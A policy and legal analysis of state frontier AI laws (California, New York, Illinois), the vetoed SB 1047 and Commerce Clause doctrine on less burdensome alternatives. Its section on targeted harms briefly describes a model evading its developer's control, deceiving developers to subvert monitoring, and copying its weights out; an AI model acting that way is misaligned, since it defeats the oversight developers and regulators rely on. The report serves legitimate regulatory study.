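# Alternatives to state rules on AI training: chip controls, dangerous materials, cybersecurity and discrimination law

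## What state AI laws ask of developers and which harms they target

Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws regulating the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models, and legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar ones. Congress has passed no equivalent. These laws, called state training rules here, put duties on a company because of how it builds or trains its models. Critics argue that controls on computer chips and weapons materials, good cybersecurity, and enforcement of discrimination law could prevent the same harms at lower cost.

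The dispute also matters in court. The dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine, bars states from unduly burdening interstate commerce even where Congress has passed no law. A state has a harder time defending its law if a less burdensome alternative would protect its residents about as well. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses of AI within their borders. Whether the alternatives are good enough depends on what the state laws require and which harms they address.

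An AI model gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust a very large set of numbers until the model performs well on its training data. These numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and legislators treat it as a rough measure of how powerful a model will be. Laws usually define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The developer is the company that builds the model, and the deployer is the company that uses it in a product or a decision, such as a bank that screens loan applicants with it. Frontier model laws also use "deploy" to mean a developer making its own model available to outsiders.

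### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a note by the law firm Goodwin, calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. New York and Illinois then copied much of it word for word, so a description of SB 53 covers most of what is in all three laws.

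The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or has started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those the developer uses for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose gross revenues, combined with those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

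Their main duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how the company manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the company uses to decide that a model has dangerous capabilities, the precautions it takes once a model crosses one, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight. The developer decides how to address each subject. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

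Every frontier developer must post a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Employees who report dangers are protected from retaliation.

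Little of this was new to the largest companies. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and gave inconsistent reporting as its reason for making the practice compulsory. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the approach "very light-touch" in its analysis of the bill.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a different kind of bill but ended up similar to California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and the negotiated amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the original imposed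 broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), differs from California's in a few important ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services runs the scheme and can write further rules, including additional reporting requirements. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts and paid its share of the office's costs. Failure to file costs $1,000 a day. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first breach of the main duties, which include a company's duty to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later breach.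 Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, and from that day large developers need a disclosure filing like New York's, renewed every year. The duty to publish a framework starts a year later, on 1 January 2028. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the maximum penalties match New York's.

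Illinois differs from the other states in requiring a yearly outside audit, which also starts in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may hold no financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, examines the developer's internal controls and reports any material departure from the act's requirements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Because the audit checks compliance, it can establish that a developer followed its framework, but it largely leaves the developer to judge whether that framework is any good.

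Mandatory audits have been hard to pass elsewhere. Legislators removed them from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before enactment, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS of six state bills with international and industry schemes. California may be reconsidering audits. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists independent audits among the subjects of bills that Newsom had signed by mid-September 2026.

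All three states left room for a federal rule. California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting requirement in place of their own incident reports. Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard includes comparable outside audits. In each case the state decides whether to accept the federal rule, whereas under preemption federal law displaces state law even if the state disagrees.

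### SB 1047 and the idea of a training rule

The phrase "training rule" fits a bill that never became law better than it fits any of these three. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. As the text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows, its duties began before training did. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, together with some expensive modifications of those models. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to

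- put in place cybersecurity adequate against sophisticated attackers;
- build the ability to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control;
- adopt a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check, including a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and the conditions for a shutdown.

The bill prohibited a developer from releasing a model, or using it for much beyond training and evaluation, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It also required yearly outside audits from 2026 and reasonable care throughout. Owners of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model and assess whether the customer meant to do so. This is a know-your-customer rule, which requires a seller to verify who a buyer is before supplying something open to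 misuse. For a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that created an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one. For a model with $100 million of training compute, the maximum for a first violation would therefore have been $10 million, ten times New York's.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a test based on cost and computing could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models whether or not they were used in high-risk settings. But he disagreed that states should stay out, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

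The law that Newsom signed exactly one year later kept the 10^26 threshold and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. It dropped the release ban, the shutdown requirement, the duties before training and the duties on computing providers. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer California, New York, Illinois or Michigan bills, and concluded that the most burdensome state proposals had failed while those that matched existing industry practice became law.

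In the enacted laws, training matters mainly for deciding who has duties. The duties concern plans, disclosure, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits. New York's drafting history gives a small example of this shift. The original version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* headed its main section "Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use", and the amended version shortened the heading to "Transparency requirements".

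Two provisions still affect training directly. New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing a frontier model in the state without a current filing, though paperwork and a fee satisfy this condition. All three states also require a company to follow its own framework, so a promise in that framework to pause training under certain conditions becomes a legal obligation, although the company could have left the promise out. Objections to compulsory shutdowns or release bans therefore apply to SB 1047, and would need a separate argument to count against the laws that have been enacted.

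### Laws on algorithmic discrimination

A second group of state laws regulates developers to prevent discrimination by automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The amount of compute used to train a system is irrelevant here, because a small program that ranks job applicants can discriminate just as a large one can.

Colorado's Senate Bill 205, enacted in 2024, was the leading example. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describes a broad duty of reasonable care on both developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, along with yearly impact assessments. The duty was preventive, so a vendor of hiring software would have had to take care to avoid discriminatory results before any applicant complained. In May 2026, before the act took effect, Colorado replaced it with a law that drops the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic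 discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

California's Assembly Bill 1018, introduced in 2025, similarly called on developers of automated decision systems to evaluate them, including for disparate impact, and to give deployers information about the results. Disparate impact is discrimination shown by a practice's unequal effects on protected groups, without proof of intent. The concept is particularly relevant to software because a model can disadvantage a group through a correlated detail, such as a postal code, that nobody chose for that purpose.

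Other bills regulate the deployers of AI systems rather than the developers. According to Tobey and colleagues, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which California's legislature passed in 2026, would forbid employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Critics of developer rules would put most duties on deployers, at the point of use.

### The harms and the proposed alternatives

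The three frontier laws define catastrophic risk in the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must take one of three forms, whose details affect how well an alternative could replace the law.

One harm the laws target is expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The concern is uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do harm with a model's help. The laws exclude information publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form, so a model that only repeats a textbook does not count.

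Another covered harm occurs when a model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This wording seems to exclude attacks in which a criminal directs the model step by step. SB 1047 was broader here because it also covered a model that gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure.

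The remaining form is loss of control, in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. The reporting rules also cover a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

The laws also address model theft. Frameworks must describe how the company secures unreleased weights, but theft of the weights is in itself a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a theft that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt.

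The table pairs each harm with the control that acts on it most directly. DNA synthesis screening, one of these controls, means checking orders for custom DNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger.

| Harm | What the state laws and bills address | Alternative said to address it |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Expert-level help from a model in making or releasing a weapon | Controls on dangerous materials, including DNA synthesis screening |
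| Cyberattack | An attack by a model without meaningful human oversight | Cybersecurity standards for likely targets |
| Loss of control over a model | A model that evades its developer's or user's control | No obvious match |
| Theft of a model | Unauthorized copying of, or access to, model weights | Cybersecurity standards for developers |
| Discrimination | Unequal treatment or effects in decisions about jobs, loans and the like | Enforcement of discrimination law against employers, lenders and AI vendors |

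Chip controls have no row of their own because they limit who can train or run a powerful model at all. They could reduce several of these dangers when the threat is a hostile government or a criminal group. They do much less about US companies that buy their chips lawfully, which are the companies the state laws mainly regulate.

The third row has a gap because loss of control can begin inside the developer's own systems, before the model has reached any customer, and the developer may be the only party in a position to notice. By contrast, a DNA supplier can refuse an order and a hospital can patch its servers, whatever the AI developer does. Strong security might stop a model from copying its weights to an outside computer, but a regulator would not learn from that alone that the model had been deceiving the people who monitor it. The state laws at least require the developer to report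 such deception if the developer finds it and it is serious enough.

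## How courts treat the question of less burdensome alternatives

The Supreme Court derives the dormant Commerce Clause from Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce among the states. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's memo for an industry group, finds three rules in the case law. A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate commerce excessively. It also may not regulate conduct that takes place wholly outside the state, though courts still dispute the limits of this rule. Courts can strike down a discriminatory law because a less burdensome alternative exists, but such alternatives matter much less when a law treats local and outside companies alike, as the frontier AI laws appear to.

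### Laws that discriminate against other states

A law discriminates when it favors local businesses over out-of-state competitors, whether openly or in practice. Once a challenger shows discrimination, the state must prove that the law has a legitimate local purpose and that no available nondiscriminatory measure would serve that purpose just as well, and few laws survive this test.

In Dean Milk Co. v. Madison (1951), the Supreme Court struck down a Madison, Wisconsin, rule that barred the sale of pasteurized milk unless an approved plant within five miles of the city center had processed and bottled it. The rule shut out a dairy company with plants in Illinois. Madison defended the rule as a health measure, and the Court accepted that purpose but ruled against the city because it had reasonable alternatives. Madison could send its inspectors to distant plants and charge the dairies for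 the trip, or it could admit milk from places that enforced standards as high as its own. The city's own health commissioner had testified that the second option would protect consumers adequately.

By contrast, the Supreme Court upheld an openly discriminatory state law in Maine v. Taylor (1986). Maine had banned imports of live baitfish because they might carry parasites or hide non-native species that could harm the state's wild fish. A bait dealer argued that Maine could inspect the shipments instead. After hearing expert witnesses, the trial court found that there was no satisfactory way to test large shipments for these dangers. The Supreme Court held that the mere possibility of developing a test did not amount to an available alternative. If a company pointed to an AI safeguard still under development, a court would probably reject that alternative for the same reason.

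The frontier laws probably won't face this demanding standard, since they sort companies by training compute and revenue, not by home state. In *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, law student Farlow argues that state AI laws are vulnerable on other grounds but concedes that none of the significant ones discriminates.

### Neutral laws and the Pike test

Courts judge most neutral laws under Pike v. Bruce Church (1970). In that case, a company grew high-quality cantaloupes in Parker, Arizona, and trucked them loose to its packing sheds in Blythe, California, 31 miles away. An Arizona official ordered it to stop shipping the fruit out of the state unpacked, because the state wanted buyers to know that such good melons came from Arizona. To obey, the company would have had to build a packing plant near Parker for about $200,000. Justice Stewart, writing for the Court, assumed that the state's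 interest was legitimate but called it "tenuous", and held that it could not justify making the company build a plant it did not need.

The opinion also stated the general rule that lawyers now call the Pike test. A law that applies evenhandedly and serves a legitimate local interest stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". How much burden a court will tolerate depends partly on the nature of the local interest and partly on whether another measure could promote that interest "as well with a lesser impact on interstate activities" (Pike, quoted by Judge Hug in *National Association of Optometrists v. Harris*, 2012).

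That clause is narrower than critics of state AI laws might like. The words "as well" mean that the alternative must protect residents about as much as the law does, so a less burdensome measure that prevents only half the harm does not qualify. The "lesser impact" must be on interstate activities, so a measure that saves AI developers money but disrupts more interstate trade does not qualify. An alternative that meets both conditions reduces the burden that the court will accept, but it does not automatically void the law.

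The Supreme Court applied the clause in Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery (1981). Minnesota had banned the sale of milk in plastic nonreturnable containers but still allowed paperboard ones. As Hug recounts, the Court found the burden "relatively minor" because milk could still cross the state line freely, although the law helped Minnesota's pulpwood industry at the expense of plastics makers elsewhere. The Court rejected all the other ways to reduce waste that the challengers suggested, because some, such as banning every nonreturnable container, would have burdened commerce more, and others, such as incentives for recycling, would probably have worked less well.

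Any proposed replacement for a state AI law would have to pass both comparisons. Restrictions on selling advanced chips, for instance, affect far more interstate trade than a duty to publish a safety framework. They also may not count as an alternative, because only the federal government could adopt them.

When a law discriminates, the state has to rule out alternatives. The Supreme Court has been less clear about who has the burden of proof on alternatives when a law is neutral. Under Pike, the challenger has to show that the law's burden is clearly excessive, and in Clover Leaf the challengers proposed the alternatives that the Court examined. A company suing over a neutral AI law should therefore expect to name a specific alternative and present evidence that it would work.

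The optometrists' case shows that the outcome can depend on whether a court classifies a law as discriminatory. California prohibited opticians from selling prescription eyewear at the same location as eye examinations, which prevented chains such as LensCrafters from offering both. In 2006 the federal trial court for the Eastern District of California found that the restrictions discriminated against interstate commerce, and struck them down because the state had failed to show that it had no other means of protecting its interests. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed in 2009 because it found no discrimination. The chains then had to argue that the neutral restrictions imposed an excessive burden, and they lost in 2012.

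Hug's opinion for the Ninth Circuit found no significant burden on interstate commerce. The restrictions ruled out a profitable way of running a shop, but anyone could still bring eyewear into California and sell it there. Because the burden was not significant, the court declined to weigh the law's benefits. Willamette Law Online's *National Association of Optometrists v. Harris* (2012) summarizes the ruling as also holding that, without a significant burden, a court need not decide whether a less restrictive alternative exists. Hug went further and wrote that it was "not clear what role possible alternative regulations play" when a law does not discriminate.

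This precedent binds federal trial courts in California. A company challenging SB 53 there would have to prove a significant burden before a judge would need to compare the law with chip controls or DNA synthesis screening. The company could not avoid this requirement by arguing that SB 53 achieves little. According to Hug, courts consider whether a safety law's benefits are illusory only when the burden is substantial, and a state defeats that claim by producing some evidence that the benefits exist, even if the evidence against them is strong.

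Neutral laws do sometimes fail the balancing test. In Edgar v. MITE Corp. (1982), the Supreme Court used it to strike down an Illinois law on corporate takeovers. Hug also noted that a significant burden can arise when states impose inconsistent rules on an activity that needs a uniform system. The usual examples come from transport. In Southern Pacific v. Arizona (1945), Arizona limited the length of trains, so a railroad had to either break up its trains at the border or obey the strictest state's limit everywhere. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy* compares this case to the complaint about a patchwork of AI laws.

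The comparison is strongest against a law that dictates how to build a model. A developer typically trains one model for customers in every state, so a state that prescribed the training would in effect prescribe it for the whole country. SB 1047 came fairly close, with its duties before training and its release ban. Under the enacted laws, a company can file a disclosure in New York and commission an audit for Illinois without building a separate model for either. It has to pay for both, but that is an ordinary cost of doing business in several states.

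### What Pork Producers changed

The leading recent decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's Proposition 12, which voters approved in 2018, bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around. California imports almost all its pork, so producers in other states initially bore most of the cost of compliance. Two industry groups sued, conceding that the law treated farmers inside and outside California alike but arguing that it controlled commerce outside the state and failed the Pike test.

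The Court affirmed the dismissal of their suit by five votes to four, but the majority did not agree on why the Pike claim failed.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is a neutral law almost automatically invalid if it controls commerce in other states? | None | All nine justices |
| Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Barrett, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
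| Can courts weigh economic costs against noneconomic benefits like these? | Roberts, Alito, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
| Should the Pike claim continue? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett |

The producers thus lost even though five justices agreed that the burden was substantial and six agreed that courts can weigh a law's burdens against its benefits. Justice Barrett thought the burden was substantial but saw no way to weigh money against California voters' moral objection to cruelty. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan thought courts could generally do such weighing but found no substantial burden.

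In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting in part, relied on cost estimates from the producers' complaint (edited opinions in Barnett and Blackman, 2023). The producers alleged that farmers would need $290 million to $348 million in additional capital to rebuild their housing for sows and make up for lost productivity. They also alleged that production costs would rise by more than $13 per pig, or 9.2 percent at the farm level. The price of pork in shops could rise by less. No court had tested the producers' estimates, because the case ended before trial. Roberts also distinguished compliance costs from harm to the national market. The producers alleged that even farmers with no wish to sell in California would have to follow its rules, because processors mix meat from many farms.

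Justice Gorsuch answered that producers could change all their farms, keep a separate supply for California, or leave the California market. Only Justices Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan joined that passage, but Arnold & Porter treats it as the opinion of the Court and concludes that future challengers will need to show more than compliance costs. The firm suggests that they look for laws that a company cannot escape by leaving the state or running a separate product line, laws whose costs it cannot pass on to customers, and laws that fall hardest on consumers in other states. This advice is sensible even though the passage lacked a majority, because Roberts was also looking for harm beyond compliance costs.

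Denning (2023), in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, counts seven justices who still accept the Pike test as an independent limit on neutral laws, though some commentators had expected the Court to abandon it. The seventh, Barrett, accepts it when a court can measure costs and benefits on a common scale. Barrett's vote is important for AI because the frontier laws are meant to prevent deaths, injuries and large property losses, which are easier to compare with compliance costs than a moral objection to pig crates is. If the same justices took the same positions, a developer who could show a substantial burden might get the five votes that the pork producers missed, but that burden is hard to show when the law mostly requires documents.

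The decision also left room for arguments about alternatives. Sotomayor wrote that courts are familiar with the Pike test's comparison of means and ends, and that it does not raise the problem that troubled Gorsuch. For example, if two measures would save the same number of lives, a judge can compare their burdens on commerce without putting a price on a life. An argument about alternatives might therefore persuade a judge who distrusts open-ended balancing. But only Kagan joined Sotomayor's opinion, and Sotomayor would require the challenger to establish a substantial burden before a court considered alternatives.

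### Regulating conduct outside the state

The producers' other theory relied mainly on cases about prices. In Healy v. Beer Institute (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law requiring beer shippers to affirm that their prices in the state were no higher than in neighboring states. The Court also said, much more broadly, that a state may not apply its law to commerce wholly outside its borders "whether or not the commerce has effects within the State". Taken literally, this would threaten any state law on AI that affected work done elsewhere.

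Before the Court decided Pork Producers, the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh argued against a literal reading of the supposed ban on extraterritorial state laws, in a draft article excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Dormant Commerce Clause and Geolocation*. National companies already adapt to state law. McDonald's writes different franchise contracts for different states, and Walmart must follow each state's privacy rules when it collects data at the checkout. Many companies find it easier to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, and nobody thinks this alone makes the rule unconstitutional. Goldsmith and Volokh concluded that the supposed ban adds little to the rules against discrimination and undue burdens.

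In Pork Producers, all nine justices rejected the broad version of the ban. Gorsuch's majority opinion explained the price cases as examples of discrimination against out-of-state competitors. The doctrine survives in a narrow form, although Denning pronounced it dead. In Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison (2025), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, struck down Minnesota's attempt to regulate the prices drug manufacturers charged wholesalers outside the state. It held that a law controlling the price of wholly out-of-state sales is invalid even if it does not discriminate. The frontier AI laws do not set prices, so this ruling gives their challengers little direct help.

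A harder problem is a company that trains its model in one state and has customers in another. The Pork Producers majority acknowledged that other parts of the Constitution, including the Due Process Clause, limit how far a state's power extends. Arnold & Porter thinks states are on relatively firm ground when they regulate AI developed, deployed or sold within their borders. The memo contrasts this with a hypothetical North Dakota law that regulates AI development in other states merely because North Dakota has an interest in safe AI. Such a law would be vulnerable, especially if that development had little effect in North Dakota.

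New York's filing requirement applies to developing, deploying or operating a frontier model at least partly in New York, which gives the state a local connection. The frontier laws also address disasters that could injure a state's residents wherever the training took place. Courts have not settled how strong a local effect must be, and cases about pork and beer are hard to apply to a small risk of a very large disaster. Less burdensome alternatives also have a limited role here, because if a state has no power over the conduct, its law fails even when nothing else would work as well.

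### Current lawsuits and the First Amendment

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in January 2026 the department announced an AI Litigation Task Force to do so. The order also directed agencies to explore withholding federal funds from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review essay critical of the order. An earlier draft, discussed in the Yale Journal on Regulation, singled out California's disclosure and reporting rules and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The draft called for claims that state laws violated the dormant Commerce Clause or that federal law preempted them. Colorado has since replaced its law with a narrower one.

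An executive order does not itself displace state law. A piece in the Yale Journal on Regulation also argues that courts should refuse to hear many dormant Commerce Clause suits brought by the Justice Department. Companies that stand to lose money normally bring such cases, while the federal executive has rarely, if ever, done so. Congress can already override the states by passing a law, and a suit by the executive would let the president seek the same result without Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

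The Harvard Law Review essay argues against the claim that differences between state laws are in themselves an unconstitutional burden. In the 1990s a federal court struck down a New York law on online material partly because publishers could not tell where their readers were. Companies can now locate users and switch features on or off by state, so the essay predicts that challenges will depend on concrete evidence that compliance is infeasible. This reasoning is convincing for a chatbot's features but less so for training, because a company cannot easily train a model one way for Texas and another way for California. That difficulty would matter more if states began to prescribe training methods.

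The Justice Department has also supported a private company's suit. On 29 July 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a Minnesota law banning AI "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. The law took effect on 1 August. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department filed a statement of interest that month invoking the executive order. It argued that Minnesota's definition of intimate body parts is broader than the federal one, so the law would cover a generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. It also warned against state measures that harm national and economic security. Minnesota's attorney general moved to dismiss the suit the next day. Because xAI is the plaintiff, the court need not decide whether the department could have sued by itself. The case also concerns what a product does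 for its users, so even a ruling against Minnesota might have little bearing on safety frameworks or incident reports.

Developers could also bring a First Amendment claim, arguing that compulsory frameworks and reports force them to speak, and alternatives can matter much more to such a claim. Under strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard, the government must prove that its law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. In Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union (2004), the Supreme Court kept a federal law on online material harmful to minors on hold because the government had not shown that filtering software would be less effective. A court applying strict scrutiny can consider alternatives without first finding a burden on interstate commerce. Under intermediate scrutiny, a law need not be the least restrictive option, but it may not restrict substantially more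 speech than necessary. The Court applied this standard in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025) when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check users' ages. Courts are more lenient still when a state requires a business to disclose uncontroversial facts about its own products. A frontier framework mixes such facts with the company's judgments about risk, so the parties would probably first dispute which standard applies.

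## The case for replacing training rules with other controls

Legislators can compare the frontier laws with their alternatives, even if courts seldom do, and critics give them several reasons to prefer the alternatives. Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy doubt that duties on developers make anyone safer. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, objects to one state making rules for a product that the whole country uses. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that laboratory equipment is easier to control than software. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wants to rely on existing law and a single federal rule.

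### Policing harmful uses

Ramaswamy and Perault are the chief legal and policy officer and the head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in technology startups, including AI companies, and so stands to gain from lighter rules. They want states to punish fraud, discrimination and deceptive business practices, whatever software the offender used. They have no constitutional objection to AI laws of this kind, and give the example of a New York bill on chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*, the firm recommends focusing on harmful use, then equipping officials to enforce existing law, and only then adjusting the law where evidence supports a change.

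They object to developer duties mainly because nobody has shown that such duties work. Writing in September 2025 about California's AB 1018 and the original RAISE Act, they doubted "any correlation between these types of procedural requirements and positive safety outcomes". A malicious company could complete all the paperwork and still sell a harmful product. The duties might even reduce safety, because a small company could spend time assessing catastrophes instead of fixing everyday faults. They also expect rules about technology to become outdated. New York's legislators had to amend the RAISE Act within months to cover distillation, which uses one model to build another, whereas a fraud law still applies when a fraudster changes software.

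Some of this criticism applies to the laws as enacted, since a careless company could write a weak framework and comply with it. But the lack of proof that the laws work is only weak evidence against them so far, because California's law has been in force for less than a year and most of the duties in New York and Illinois have not begun. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) complain that judges have almost no systematic data on the costs or benefits of state AI laws, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier confidence that the benefits are small. They propose that every state AI bill come with an estimate of its burdens, evidence of its benefits, and a list of the less burdensome options that legislators considered and why they rejected them. They accept that such a record would help some laws survive in court.

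Their other complaint is that "Little Tech", their term for startups and open-source developers, often cannot avoid a state or pass on the cost as the pork producers could. A company that publishes an open model, whose weights anyone can download, cannot keep it out of New York, and a company that gives its chatbot away has no price to raise. Perault and Ramaswamy concede that a judge might treat free access as just a preferred way of doing business, but reply that New York could then end free access nationwide.

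This complaint is now much weaker for startups, because the enacted laws put most duties on companies with revenues above $500 million. It still applies to large companies that publish open models, although the duties they cannot avoid mostly involve documents and reports.

### One model for every state

Frazier's objection would apply even if the rules worked. Frazier (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, told a House subcommittee that "a pig is a pig", while a model trained to meet one state's requirements will differ from a model trained to meet another's. Training can take months and enormous computing power, so no company can afford to train 50 versions. A large state's training requirements therefore affect users everywhere. Frazier, in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, adds that farmers can afford to build new pens for California,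 whereas training a second frontier model is a billion-dollar project. In an article published by the R Street Institute, Frazier and Thierer compare training to baking cookies, which are ruined if salt replaces the sugar.

Frazier also objects on democratic grounds, because people in Ohio cannot vote out legislators in Albany. The RAISE Act's sponsor said the bill would "keep everyone in the city, state, country, and world safe" from extreme risks. In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, Frazier calls this attitude a "state savior complex". Frazier would let Congress govern how companies develop frontier models and states govern how people use them. A school district's policy on when teachers may use AI, for instance, affects only that community.

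*A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (Frazier, 2025) drafts a federal bill based on this division. For three years, the bill would block state laws on how developers train and release models, unless a state obtained a waiver. It would preserve state laws on use. Its examples of blocked laws include technical standards for training, licenses for developers, safety testing requirements and limits on release. A duty to publish a safety framework is not among the examples, though the bill's general wording might cover one.

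The contrast with pigs is weaker than it sounds, because the pork producers also alleged that California's rule would reach farmers who did not sell there. More importantly, Frazier's argument works only against a law that changes training, and the enacted laws mostly do not. Frazier and Thierer acknowledge in their joint article that California and New York moderated their bills. FEE's *Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2026), by Frazier and Antoine Langrée, nevertheless ranks both states' laws among those most open to challenge, partly because they regulate AI companies before deployment in the state.

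Even if the argument is correct, it is only a reason for one national body to make the rules. It is not evidence that chip controls or DNA screening would protect people as well as training rules would.

### The obstruction doctrine

Frazier (2026) tries to give this objection a firmer legal basis in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, published in July 2026 by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The paper starts from Buck v. Kuykendall, a 1925 Supreme Court case. Buck wanted to run buses between Seattle and Portland. Oregon approved, but Washington refused a certificate because it thought the route already had enough transport. Justice Brandeis, writing for the Court, held that Washington was preventing competition rather than making its highways safer or preserving them.

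Frazier draws three tests from the opinion. A state law is unconstitutional if it

- closes off access to a national market;
- splits up a subject that needs one national rule;
- hinders an established federal initiative.

Later cases supply further support. In Great A&P Tea Co. v. Cottrell (1976), the Court struck down Mississippi's ban on milk from states that would not accept Mississippi's milk. The Arizona train case supports the national uniformity test. In Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways (1981), the Court struck down Iowa's limit on truck length, citing a federal interest in efficient and safe transport but no particular statute that Iowa had violated. Frazier concludes that the RAISE Act fails the uniformity test and that SB 1047 would have failed the market access test.

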